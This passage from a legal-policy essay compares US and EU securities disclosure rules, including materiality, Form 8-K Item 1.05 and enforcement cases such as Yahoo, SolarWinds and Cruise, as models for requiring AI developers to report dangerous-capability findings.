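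The calculation so far counts damage to everyone, but securities law counts damage to outsiders only insofar as it matters to investors. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's May 2026 funding round valued the company at $965 billion. California's AI safety law, SB 53, treats more than $1 billion of damage from a single incident as catastrophic, but $1 billion is only about 0.1% of that valuation. The $200 million of expected damage from the biology trial is about 0.02%, even if the company paid for all of it. Based on those percentages alone, an investor would have little reason to be concerned.

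Georgiev (2017) argued in *Too Big to Disclose* that the largest companies can lawfully keep quiet about very large matters, because courts and companies applying securities law judge a fact's importance relative to the size of the business. In 2011 Microsoft agreed to buy Skype for $8.5 billion, or 7.8% of its assets, and did not file the agreement with the SEC, although it was Microsoft's biggest deal up to then. Georgiev found that Microsoft had bought 76 private companies over ten years without disclosing any of the agreements, although two of the deals led to $13 billion of write-offs.

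Judging materiality relative to a company's size would have a perverse effect in AI. Damage of $1 billion is 10% of the value of a $10 billion start-up, so the start-up might have to disclose a finding that Anthropic or Alphabet could withhold, even though the largest developers usually have the most capable models. Georgiev proposed adding fixed dollar thresholds to the materiality test. The $1 billion in SB 53 is such an amount, since it doesn't change with the developer's size.

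Limited liability also widens the gap between what investors lose and what the public loses. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so if a disaster wipes out the company, they lose the same amount whether the disaster costs the world $1 trillion or $10 trillion. An investor who also owns shares in most other companies would care about the difference, but the materiality test concerns the decision to buy or sell this company's shares.

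One reply, suggested by Matrixx, is that harm to outsiders can reach shareholders through liability, regulation and reputation. Losing the sense of smell harmed Zicam's users, but it became material to investors because it could lead to lawsuits, action by the FDA and the collapse of the company's main product. Matrixx's shares fell by about 12% after a news report that the agency was looking into complaints. Government action can hurt an AI company's shareholders even before anyone has been harmed. After Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic said could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue, according to The Next Web.

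The 0.1% figure also looks less reassuring when compared with the company's profits. Anthropic expected an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026, so a $1 billion bill would have wiped out nearly two quarters of profit at that rate. A finding that led regulators to stop sales could cost more. Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion for the same quarter, so halting half its business for a month would have cost about $1.8 billion in sales.

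This reply works better for some dangers than for others. Doctors could connect a burning nasal gel with the symptoms that followed, but investigators might never learn which model, if any, helped someone make a pathogen. A company that expects nobody to trace the harm has little liability to disclose. Relying on regulation is also somewhat circular. A finding is more material if an authority is likely to act on it, but the authority can only act if it finds out. If the developer keeps its tests secret and officials have few other sources, the risk of regulation is small, which makes the finding less material.

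Materiality also covers good news, as it did with the copper mine. A developer might well have to tell investors about a capability like Mythos's skill at finding software flaws, though it would probably present that skill as a selling point.

### The argument for using materiality anyway

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues think AI disclosure should be based on materiality instead of capability thresholds (*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, 2025). In their view, the thresholds are arbitrary and technical, whereas courts, boards and investors have long experience judging what affects a company's operations, customers and finances. Disclosure would also let markets discipline companies, because those that managed AI well could raise money more cheaply.

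Strauss and colleagues have some evidence that companies now disclose too little. They collected 7,856 AI-related Forms 8-K that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all the filings dealt with commercial matters such as licensing deals. Two-thirds of those they could classify by tone were positive, and safety rarely came up. More than half of the Fortune 500 named AI as a risk in their annual reports for 2024, but often in stock phrases. Strauss and colleagues propose that the SEC explain which AI events are material and, among other changes, create a new item on Form 8-K for them.

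Their examples of an "AI incident" are a model that misprices loans, an outage, an error that a company has to correct for its customers, and sudden loss of access to another company's model. "The trigger is the impact itself", they write. Using impact as the trigger avoids some of the trouble with thresholds, such as a developer rewording its definition of a dangerous model between tests, because the developer can't define away a service failure that its customers have noticed.

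The drawback is that the public would have to wait until a finding affected the business. Astra was unreleased when OpenAI first found that it could not rule out the Critical level, so the model had no customers to harm and no revenue to lose. Nothing in the list of incidents would have required a publicly traded company in the same position to file. Strauss and colleagues also want companies to watch for warning signs, including changes to safety guardrails and a rise in how often users get around them. But these signs would only prompt the company's lawyers to consider whether to disclose, and most of the signs appear once people are already using the model.

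A finding can be material before anything has gone wrong. Strauss and colleagues note in a footnote that the materiality test weighs the probability of an event against its magnitude, and that people who study AI risk reason in the same way. Texas Gulf's first core was material before the company had mined any copper. An incident rule that applies only after something has gone wrong leaves out the part of the test that would be most useful for dangerous capabilities.

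Strauss and O'Reilly may accept this because they have a different danger in mind. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (2025), they say that a runaway AI causing a catastrophe has no place in corporate filings, and that the risks worth disclosing come from companies competing for markets. Misuse doesn't fit neatly into either category. A model that helps a novice make a pathogen hasn't escaped anyone's control, and a company might release it too early because of competition. Their approach seems right for problems like faulty lending decisions, where the damage quickly reaches customers and the company's accounts. It is much weaker for rare disasters that harm people who never did business with the company.

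### A reasonable public-safety official

Lawmakers could keep the structure of the test but replace the reasonable investor with a reasonable public-safety official. A finding would be material if there were a substantial likelihood that such an official would consider it important in deciding whether to act, for example by asking the developer to delay a release.

The size of the damage relative to the company's valuation would no longer matter. An official responsible for public health would consider $1 billion of damage equally serious whether it came from a start-up's model or from Google's. Liability wouldn't matter either, so harm that nobody could trace to the company would count in full. In the biology example, an investor could reasonably disregard $200 million of expected damage, most of which other people would bear, but an official who could reduce it with a few phone calls would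 want to know about it.

A developer would find the total mix of information harder to judge than a company disclosing to investors does. Most of what investors know about a company is public, so its lawyers can look it up. Officials, however, may have classified intelligence or confidential reports from other developers. A result that looks minor to the developer that obtained it may be the third of its kind that month, or may match something officials know a terrorist group is attempting. Since the developer can't know this, it should report more readily than it would to investors, and officials should periodically tell developers what kinds of results they are looking for.

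Someone would also have to decide how cautious a reasonable official is. In Texas Gulf, the trial judge wanted a conservative standard, but the appeals court said that speculators deserved protection as well. The equivalent of a speculator here is an official whose job is to prepare for unlikely disasters. If "reasonable" meant an average, busy civil servant, developers could argue that a 5% chance of a dangerous capability was too remote to mention, even though emergency planners regularly prepare for less likely events.

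Courts would have less evidence and precedent to guide them, at least at first. When they judge what matters to investors, they can look at share prices, and in Texas Gulf they also had the insiders' purchases. No market price reflects how concerned an official would be about a finding, and AI developers would have nothing like the half century of decisions since TSC that securities lawyers can consult. The law could partly make up for this by giving examples of findings that would normally count as material, such as a test result that leads a developer to restrict its own staff's use of a model.

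## The duty to speak and the clock

A listed American company can lawfully keep a fact quiet for weeks or months even if it easily passes the materiality test. The test only determines whether the fact is important enough, and some other rule has to require disclosure and set a deadline. In the European Union, by contrast, the rule is roughly that a listed company must publish important news as soon as it has it, with exceptions.

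### When silence is lawful

The leading American case on silence involved Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation, which owned a business that stored No. 6 fuel oil, a refining by-product that typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

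Moab Partners, an investor, sued for fraud under Rule 10b-5. It relied on Item 303, an SEC requirement that companies describe known trends likely to have a material effect on their sales or income. Moab argued that investors know about this requirement, so when a company mentions no such trend, they conclude that there isn't one. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). The part of Rule 10b-5 that Moab relied on covers an omission only if it makes "statements made" misleading, so an investor has to point to a statement. Investors can't sue under that part of the rule over a "pure omission", in which a company says nothing at all about a subject, but the SEC can still take action against the company for breaking Item 303.

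A half-truth is different because the company has chosen to talk about the subject. Matrixx warned investors that product liability claims could hurt its business when two customers had already sued. A listed AI developer would risk liability in the same way if it told investors that none of its released models was above a threshold while its staff had results suggesting that the next one was. The statement would be accurate, but many investors would take it as reassurance about the company's technology in general. If the company had said nothing about thresholds, it would probably not be liable.

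Insiders can't trade on an undisclosed material fact, as the court held in the Texas Gulf case, so a company that wants to stay silent has to keep its own staff from trading its shares. American courts disagree about whether a company has to update a statement that was true when made but later becomes misleading. This matters for AI because a developer may truthfully announce in March that a model lacks some ability and find in June that better tools have given the model that ability.

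The duty is much stricter when a company sells shares to the public. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable if its registration statement omits a material fact "required to be stated therein", even if the omission makes no statement misleading. The registration form requires a company to disclose a great deal, including its main risks and known trends, though not every material fact. A developer going public can therefore withhold much less than one whose shares already trade.

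This stricter duty applies only to the registration statement. Courts judge that document as it stood when it took effect, so a worrying test result from the following week wouldn't make it wrong. After that, the company returns to the ordinary reporting schedule. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports each year with one half-yearly report, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). A company that chose this option could lawfully stay silent for longer.

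If lawmakers want developers to report dangerous capabilities, *Macquarie* suggests they should make failure to report itself an offence, as Section 11 does. A law that only punished misleading statements would reward developers for saying as little as possible about their tests, and the companies that now publish the most about their models would face the greatest legal risk.

### Four business days from a decision

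Companies file Form 8-K when a listed event occurs, rather than on the regular reporting calendar. In 2023 the SEC added material cyberattacks to the list as Item 1.05, effective December 18. Item 1.05 is probably the closest thing in securities law to a duty to report a dangerous capability, because in both cases technical staff find something worrying, can't tell at first how serious it is, and could help an attacker by describing it too fully.

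A company has four business days to file, counted from the day it determines that the incident is material, not from the day of the attack or its discovery. When the SEC (2023) adopted the rule, it expected that most companies would be unable to judge materiality on the day they discovered an incident, but it refused to let them wait until they had contained the attack. The SEC accepted that some incidents would turn out to be less serious than they first looked, but it thought shares would be more mispriced if investors traded without knowing about the incidents at all.

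Because the company controls when this clock starts, the SEC also requires the company to make its determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. An earlier draft required this "as soon as reasonably practicable", which commenters feared would push companies to draw conclusions before they had the evidence.

The SEC also gave examples of unreasonable delay. If a board committee decides whether incidents are material, the company can't deliberately delay the meeting past the time it normally takes to convene the members. It can't gain time by extending its internal deadlines for assessing incidents or changing the criteria for referring them to management. It also can't always wait for the full facts. If intruders have reached its most valuable systems, it may know enough to call the incident material before its engineers have worked out what the intruders took.

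A reporting duty that started with a developer's determination would need a similar rule, and most of the SEC's examples carry over. A developer could postpone the meeting at which its safety leaders review the results, or order another round of tests that its framework doesn't call for. Changes to internal procedures would be harder to judge, because a developer such as Anthropic can have plausible reasons to revise its policy often. An authority would have to decide whether a change made while staff were assessing a worrying result was an improvement or a way to delay reporting. A simple precaution would be to judge each finding under the version of the framework in force when testers obtained it.

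The phrase "without unreasonable delay" may also be less effective for AI than for cyberattacks. Outsiders often learn of an attack because a website goes down or the thieves offer the data for sale, and they can then ask when the company knew. Nobody outside the developer sees a test result, so a rule against delay would be hard to apply unless developers had to record the date of each significant finding. The rule would be safer with a fixed limit as well, such as thirty days from the finding, whether or not the developer had reached a determination.

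The filing doesn't have to say much. The company describes the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its material effects, including harm that is hard to measure in dollars, such as damage to its reputation. The SEC dropped a proposal to make companies say whether they had fixed the problem. Companies may also leave out technical details about their systems, weaknesses and planned response if disclosing them would make it harder to deal with the attack. If the company doesn't yet know the effects, it says so and files an amendment within four business days of finding out. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide by a company that sells data on SEC filings, gives the example of River Financial, which filed on June 25, 2026 and amended the filing three times over the next five weeks.

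A capability report could work the same way. The developer would first say that it couldn't rule out having crossed the threshold, then add results as they came in. A public version could name the danger and leave out the tasks the model had completed.

The SEC also made clear that a company may warn the government, or other companies facing the same threat, before it has decided whether an incident is material. The warning doesn't necessarily start the four-day clock. Without this assurance, lawyers might have told their clients to warn no one until they were ready to disclose the incident publicly. The same problem could easily arise in AI if an early, confidential report to an authority counted as an admission that a model had crossed a threshold.

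Congress chose an earlier starting point for reports to the government. Under a 2022 law on critical infrastructure, companies in sectors such as energy, finance and healthcare will have to report serious cyber incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours of discovery. The duty depends on CISA rules that five banking associations still described as forthcoming in April 2026. Once it applies, a listed bank's deadline for telling the authority will run from discovery, while its separate deadline for telling the public will run from its own determination. This arrangement seems well suited to capability findings, because an authority can use uncertain information that would do little to help the public.

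### Who can stop the clock

A company can postpone an Item 1.05 filing only if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and notifies the SEC in writing. The first postponement can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can allow a final extension of up to 60 days, but only for national security. To delay beyond those 120 days, the company needs an exemption from the SEC.

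AT&T used this procedure in 2024. According to its Form 8-K of July 12 that year, the company learned on April 19 that someone claimed to have copied its customers' call records. The Justice Department approved a delay on May 9 and again on June 5. Customers and investors heard about the theft twelve weeks after AT&T did, but federal investigators had known for much of that time.

For AI, the useful part of this design is that someone other than the company decides whether disclosure can be delayed. A developer with a finding too dangerous to publish would have to show it to an official to get permission to withhold it. The time limits fit AI less well, because a company can usually repair a hacked network within a few months, while a method for making a pathogen may be just as dangerous after 120 days.

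### What companies have filed

At first, companies filed quickly and often unnecessarily. Morrison (2024), in *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure*, reported Debevoise's analysis of the first eleven companies to use the new item. On average they filed 5.45 business days after detecting the incident, and eight filed within four business days of detection, although the four-day period starts only when a company determines that the incident is material. Nine of the eleven identified no material impact. Some may have wanted to be open, or may have understood materiality more broadly than the SEC does. Others probably feared being accused of delay later.

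An Item 1.05 filing is supposed to mean that an incident is material. If companies also use it for minor incidents, investors can't tell which ones to worry about. On May 21, 2024, the director of the SEC's corporation finance division asked companies to file voluntary reports under Item 8.01, a general heading for other events. Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity* explains that the director wanted to stop investors from misreading early reports, not to discourage companies from making them. A company that files under Item 8.01 and later decides that the incident is material has four business days from that decision to file under Item 1.05.

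Companies switched from Item 1.05 to Item 8.01 almost at once. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) counted 17 companies that used Item 1.05 in the five months before the statement and nine in the seven months after it. *Cyber Disclosure* (2025) counted 28 that used Item 8.01 between the statement and February 2025. A later count by the firm, summarised in compliancehub.wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity 8-K Disclosure Two-Year Tracker 2026*, found 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01 by May 2026. These figures suggest that only about three more companies reported a material incident in fifteen months. Totals depend on the counting method, and edgar.tools' *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, a commercial database, listed 48 companies under Item 1.05 by June 2026. Both Item 1.05 totals are small for a country with thousands of listed companies.

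The retailer Five Below made a typical voluntary report. On July 15, 2026, it noticed odd activity on an employee's computer and found that an intruder had used social engineering to get in the day before and had copied some files. It filed under Item 8.01 on July 22, five business days later, according to *List all cybersecurity incidents in a date range*. No deadline applied unless the company determined that the incident was material.

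Most incidents that companies first reported voluntarily never led to a filing under Item 1.05. Perhaps most of them were minor. Some companies may also never have decided whether the incident was material, since a voluntary report relieves public pressure without settling the legal question. The counts are consistent with both explanations. Strauss and colleagues think the rule has worked, because companies now disclose cyber incidents sooner and in a more comparable form. The early filings support the claim about speed, but the claim about comparability is weaker because most reports come under a heading with no required contents.

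A regulator of AI developers could avoid the confusion of early 2024 by using separate labels from the start, one for a finding that a developer can't rule out a crossing and one for a determination that a crossing has occurred. It should probably make both reports mandatory. The SEC could leave the earlier report voluntary because it only had to protect investors, who can usually wait a few weeks for a definite answer.

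In May 2025 the five banking associations petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05. They repeated the request in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), arguing that companies already had to disclose material incidents under general rules and that cyberattacks didn't warrant a special one. Covington's *Preparing for the 2026 Reporting Season in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* (2025) reported that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, doubted whether the requirement was useful. Covington expected the SEC to revise it or give it less attention. According to SIFMA, Atkins has also declined to require specific disclosures about AI risks, so a Form 8-K item for dangerous capabilities looks unlikely for now.

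The rule has nonetheless survived so far. In January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026) noted that the SEC hadn't rolled it back. The agency then planned to issue a broad proposal in October to "rationalize disclosure practices," according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026). The proposal it issued in November, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), concerns executives' pay. Item 1.05 therefore appears to be still in force in December 2026, but the SEC may not keep it, which matters to lawmakers who would copy it.

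### The European rule

European law, by contrast, makes disclosure the default. Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires a company to publish inside information that directly concerns it "as soon as possible". Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to affect the share price significantly if it came out. The duty applies even if the company has said nothing misleading and the event isn't on a list of events that must be disclosed. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb has pointed out that the regulation can also reach American companies whose shares or bonds trade in the EU. Article 17, however, applies only if the company asked for or approved the trading.

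The company may delay publication on its own responsibility if it meets three conditions. First, immediate disclosure must be likely to harm its legitimate interests, for example by ruining a negotiation. Second, it must be able to keep the information secret. Third, the information must not contradict the company's latest public communication on the same subject, so a company that has told investors a product is on schedule can't delay the news that it is late. Until June 2026, the third condition was instead that the delay was unlikely to mislead the public. Once the company publishes, it must tell the financial regulator that it delayed, and in some countries it must explain its reasons only if the regulator asks.

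Under this system, a European company decides for itself whether to delay disclosure and answers for the decision afterwards, whereas an American company needs the Attorney General's agreement before it delays disclosing a cyberattack. The European method would be risky for dangerous capabilities, since an authority might learn of the delay only when it was too late to act.

The hardest cases under Article 17 involve events that develop in stages. In May 2005 Jürgen Schrempp, chief executive of the carmaker DaimlerChrysler, told the chairman of its supervisory board that he was thinking of leaving early. More people learned of the plan over the following weeks. On July 28 the supervisory board approved it, the company announced it, and the share price rose sharply. Markus Geltl, an investor who had sold his shares before the announcement, argued that the company should have disclosed the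 plan sooner.

The EU's Court of Justice largely accepted the principle behind this claim in *Geltl v Daimler* (2012). It held that an intermediate step, such as the conversation in May, can itself be inside information, so a company can't assume it has nothing to disclose until the final decision. For future events, the court required a realistic prospect that the event would happen, but not a high probability. The EU later wrote the point about intermediate steps into the Market Abuse Regulation.

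But the court also refused to lower the required probability when the possible effect on the share price was very large. American courts weigh probability against the size of the effect, as they did with Texas Gulf's copper. If a test suggests a 5% chance that an AI model could help cause a pandemic, American courts can treat the danger as material because the harm would be so great. Under *Geltl*, a 5% chance probably isn't a realistic prospect, so the developer could have to disclose only if the test result itself counted as inside information, as something that had already happened.

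The EU's Listing Act, a 2024 package of reforms, has since amended Article 17. From June 5, 2026, companies no longer have to publish the intermediate steps of a drawn-out process, only the final event, as soon as possible after it occurs. Many companies had found it hard to tell which stage of a negotiation required disclosure, and early announcements could mislead investors about deals that later fell through. A&O Shearman's *EU MAR has moved on* stresses that the definition of inside information and the ban on insider dealing are unchanged. A manager who knows about merger talks still can't trade on them. The company must also keep the talks secret and publish if they leak. The United Kingdom, which copied the regulation when it left the EU, still has the older version.

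The reform makes sense for mergers, but it starts the European disclosure clock at a decision, whereas the previous rule could start it at an early sign. The amended article has nothing like the SEC's rule against unreasonable delay in reaching that decision. Companies negotiating a merger usually have commercial reasons to finish, but a developer assessing a dangerous model may have commercial reasons to leave the assessment unfinished.

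### Astra's dates under both regimes

OpenAI's decisions about Astra show how much the starting point matters. The company reached its preliminary finding on August 6, 2026, announced its determination on September 1 and released the model on September 3. Suppose OpenAI had been listed in New York and Frankfurt, that investors would have considered the news important, and that the company had wanted to disclose as late as the law allowed.

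In the United States, no item on Form 8-K covers a dangerous capability, so OpenAI could have kept quiet until its next periodic report. If it had already filed its second-quarter report, the next one would have been due in early November. Under the SEC's half-yearly proposal, it might have had nothing to file until its annual report in about March 2027. Even then, it would have had to mention Astra only if the finding fell under one of the report's headings, such as known trends, or if leaving it out made another statement in the report misleading.

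Suppose Form 8-K had an item for capability thresholds with the same wording as Item 1.05. If OpenAI had made its determination on Tuesday, September 1, it would have had until Tuesday, September 8 to file, because Monday was Labor Day. The public could then have been using Astra for five days before the company had to disclose anything. If the Attorney General had granted every possible extension, the deadline would have moved to January 6, 2027. Under the rule against unreasonable delay, an authority could have argued that OpenAI knew enough on August 6, when it paused some of its own work with the model, and that the filing was therefore due on August 12. OpenAI would have replied, truthfully, that it was still testing.

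In Frankfurt, when OpenAI had to disclose depends on whether testing a model counts as a drawn-out process. If it does, the August tests were intermediate steps, and OpenAI had to publish only the final event on September 1. But it seems better to treat testing as the discovery of a one-off event, because a test reveals an ability the model already has, while negotiations create a merger. The Listing Act's preamble says that companies should disclose one-off events as soon as they become aware of them, particularly events outside their control. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to publish in early August unless it met the conditions for delay. No court has yet decided how the new text applies to a case like this.

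| Rule | Event that starts the clock | Latest disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| US rules as they stand | None | Early November 2026, if a report covers it at all |
| Item 1.05's wording, determination on September 1 | Determination | September 8 |
| Item 1.05's wording, determination on August 6 | Determination | August 12 |
| Article 17, testing as a drawn-out process | Final event | As soon as possible after September 1 |
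| Article 17, testing as a one-off event | Finding | As soon as possible after August 6, unless the company may delay |

OpenAI published its finding on August 7, earlier than most of these rules would have required. It expected to need new security measures that its staff and partners would notice, so secrecy may not have been realistic. A developer with a biology result known to a dozen people would find it much easier to delay disclosure.

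### Developers without listed shares

As a private company, OpenAI was outside almost all of these rules. Section 11 applies only to registered share offerings, and Article 17 only to companies whose securities trade in Europe. The ban on fraud covers private companies, but after *Macquarie* it largely does not apply to those that say nothing.

A large American company has to register with the SEC and start reporting once enough people hold its shares, even if it never lists on a stock exchange. The limit used to be 500 holders of record, which helped push Google and Facebook into going public. In 2012 Congress raised it to 2,000, or 500 who are not accredited investors (people whose wealth or income the SEC treats as a sign they can look after themselves). Strauss and colleagues point out that employees paid in shares don't count towards the total, and that a fund set up to hold one company's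 shares counts as a single holder. If 300 people invest in a developer through such a fund, they add one holder to the total.

Strauss and colleagues want Congress to reverse these changes so that the largest AI companies have to report. That would cover a developer the size of OpenAI, but the duty would still depend on the number of shareholders. A company with a few rich backers, or one owned by a foreign government or a single billionaire, could train an equally dangerous model and never reach the limit.

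Information about a private developer can sometimes come out through a listed company that owns part of it, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. But the listed company would have to know about the finding, and the finding would have to be material to its own much larger business. OpenAI's confidential draft registration statement doesn't yet create liability under Section 11, which begins only when a registration statement takes effect.

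## How disclosure duties are enforced

In the United States, the SEC, federal prosecutors and investors can all take a company to court over late or misleading disclosure, but they have to prove different things. Employees rarely sue over disclosure, though they often supply the evidence.

### Who can act and what they have to prove

Of those who can enforce disclosure duties, the SEC has the least to prove. If a listed company files a report late or omits something the form requires, the SEC doesn't have to show intent to deceive. If the company misled people while selling securities, negligence can be enough. The SEC has to prove scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or recklessness, only under stricter fraud provisions such as Rule 10b-5. It never has to show that an investor lost money.

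Prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant broke the law wilfully, but they can ask for prison sentences. They can also charge crimes that don't involve investors, such as giving a federal agency a false record to influence its investigation.

Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 have the hardest task. They have to prove that the company made a misleading statement about a material fact, that it did so with scienter, that the statement was connected with trading in the shares, that they relied on it, and that it caused their losses. Since the Basic case, courts have usually presumed reliance when shares trade on a busy market, because the price reflects what the company has said publicly. But in 1995 Congress made scienter harder to allege by requiring investors to set out facts at the start of the case that support a "strong inference" of it. The suit fails unless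 the judge finds the guilty explanation at least as convincing as any innocent one. Until investors pass this test, they generally can't demand the company's internal documents, where they would find most of the evidence.

Requiring proof of a loss also works badly for dangerous capabilities. People who buy shares while a company hides bad news lose money when the news comes out and the price falls. But if investors saw a crossed threshold as good news, like the copper in Ontario, the price would rise, and only people who had sold too cheaply would have a claim. If the finding never came out, nobody could show a loss, however dangerous the model was.

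Section 11 claims are easier for investors to prove. People who bought shares issued under a misleading registration statement don't have to prove scienter, and they usually don't have to show that they read the statement. Anthropic has faced the risk of such claims since its shares began trading in November 2026.

Whistleblowers don't have to prove a violation. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money collected. Because the tip has to concern a breach of securities law, a researcher at a private developer who told the SEC about a hidden test result could earn an award only if the company had also misled someone who traded its shares. California's SB 53 separately protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

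### Yahoo and the SolarWinds hack

Most of the SEC's experience with hidden technical findings comes from data breaches. In December 2014, Russian hackers stole usernames, encrypted passwords, birthdates and other details of hundreds of millions of Yahoo accounts. Yahoo's security team knew within days and called the stolen data the company's "crown jewels". Senior managers and the legal department also learned of the breach. But for the next two years, Yahoo said in its quarterly and annual reports only that it faced the risk of data breaches. It told the public about the theft in 2016, when it was about to sell its main business to Verizon.

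In 2018 the company, by then called Altaba, agreed to pay $35 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2018). Davis Polk's *With $35 Million Fine, SEC Shows Late Cyberbreach Disclosure Can Result in Enforcement* noted that this was the SEC's first case against a listed company for disclosing a breach too late. None of the provisions in the settlement required proof of scienter.

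The SEC objected that Yahoo's warnings, like Matrixx's warning about lawsuits, described something that had already happened as only a possibility. It also faulted Yahoo for lacking a procedure to get its security team's reports to the people who decided what to disclose. Listed companies must have such procedures, known as disclosure controls, so the SEC can act on a missing procedure even if it can't show who chose to keep quiet. That power could be useful against a developer whose evaluators write up an alarming result that never reaches the lawyers preparing its filings.

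In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, SolarWinds' network management program, and used the code to break into the systems of some customers who installed the update. Four years later the SEC penalised four technology companies for playing down what the same hackers had done to them. The pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2024) reproduced the announcement in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*. Unisys knew that the hackers had got in twice and taken gigabytes of data, but described such attacks as hypothetical. Check Point knew of a break-in but gave only generic warnings. Avaya told investors that the intruder had read a limited number of emails, when it knew that the intruder had also opened at least 145 files in its cloud storage. Mimecast disclosed an attack but not what kind of code the hackers had taken or how many encrypted passwords and other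 credentials they had reached.

Unisys paid $4 million and the other three companies paid about $1 million each. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* explains that the SEC accused all four of negligence, so it didn't need to prove scienter. The companies settled, so no court ruled on whether the missing details were material.

A court did rule on the SEC's case against SolarWinds itself. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024), the SEC alleged that they had misled investors before the attack, in blog posts, press releases, regular reports and a security statement on the company's website, and after it, in two Forms 8-K.

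In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims. SolarWinds had warned investors about the particular risks it faced, and the judge held that such warnings didn't need "maximum specificity", according to Fenwick's *SEC v. SolarWinds*. The claims about the Forms 8-K failed because the company had described the attack in dire terms, based on what it knew at the time. JD Supra's *SEC v. SolarWinds* reports that only the claim about the security statement survived. The SEC had plausibly alleged that the statement's specific assertions about the company's passwords and who could access its systems were false.

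The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed in principle to settle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). In November the SEC instead dropped the case permanently. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) gives no reason beyond "the exercise of its discretion".

No appeals court reviewed the SolarWinds ruling, so it is weak precedent, but its logic would suit AI reporting. A developer that quickly disclosed the worst it knew would be fairly safe from liability, even if it later turned out to have missed something, but it could be liable if it published precise claims about its safeguards that its staff knew were wrong. The SEC could use SolarWinds' statement even though the company had posted it on a public website for customers. A listed developer's safety framework and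 the documents it publishes with each model could therefore also be used against it in a securities case.

### Cruise's missing twenty feet

The closest case to an AI developer hiding a capability finding involves Cruise, a self-driving car company majority-owned by General Motors. Cruise concealed what its AI system had done when it had to account for the system to safety regulators, journalists and investors at the same time.

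On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car's software failed to detect that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, seriously injuring her.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, learned of the dragging within hours. A law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate found that he had insisted on approving any video or statement for the media. On October 3, Cruise gave journalists a video that ended before the dragging and told them that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman.

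Cruise's reports to regulators were little better. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a videoconference that morning between Cruise and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. Cruise's employees didn't mention the dragging, and when they tried to play the full video, technical problems kept the crucial part from showing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report, which had to cover events after the crash but also omitted the dragging. It sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but another report ten days after the accident still didn't correct the record. Cruise filed a complete account the following month, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

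The public learned the truth on October 24, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits. By November 8 Cruise had halted its driverless service nationwide and recalled all its cars.

Three authorities then imposed penalties. Cruise offered to pay $75,000 to the CPUC, California's utilities commission, which also regulates robotaxi services. The commission asked why that amount was reasonable when the law allowed $7,500 for each of the 15 days the company had withheld the details. Cruise raised its offer to that maximum of $112,500, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

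Cruise settled with NHTSA for $1.5 million and at least two years of closer supervision, with quarterly meetings and reports on software updates. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false record to influence an investigation. It paid $500,000 under an agreement that lets the prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks the terms within three years. The prosecutors gave Cruise credit for cooperating and publishing the results of its internal investigation.

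The criminal case against Cruise was based on a false report it filed with a federal agency, despite its duty to file an accurate one. The case didn't depend on share prices or investors' losses. If Congress required AI developers to report findings to a federal authority, prosecutors could probably use the same offence against a private developer that falsified a report to mislead investigators.

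### "Level 4" and "fully driverless"

GM's investors sued in December 2023, in *Shamoon v. GM*, over Cruise's account of the accident and years of earlier statements about its technology. In March 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar decided which of the investors' claims could go ahead (*In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, on FindLaw). A judge at this stage assumes that the investors' factual allegations are true, so she did not find that anyone had committed fraud. But her reasoning shows how a court compares what a company says about an AI system with what its staff know.

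| Statement | How the judge thought investors would read it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Fully driverless" | No safety driver in the car | Dismissed, because this was true |
| "The human out of the loop" | No human input at all | Plausibly false, but dismissed for lack of scienter |
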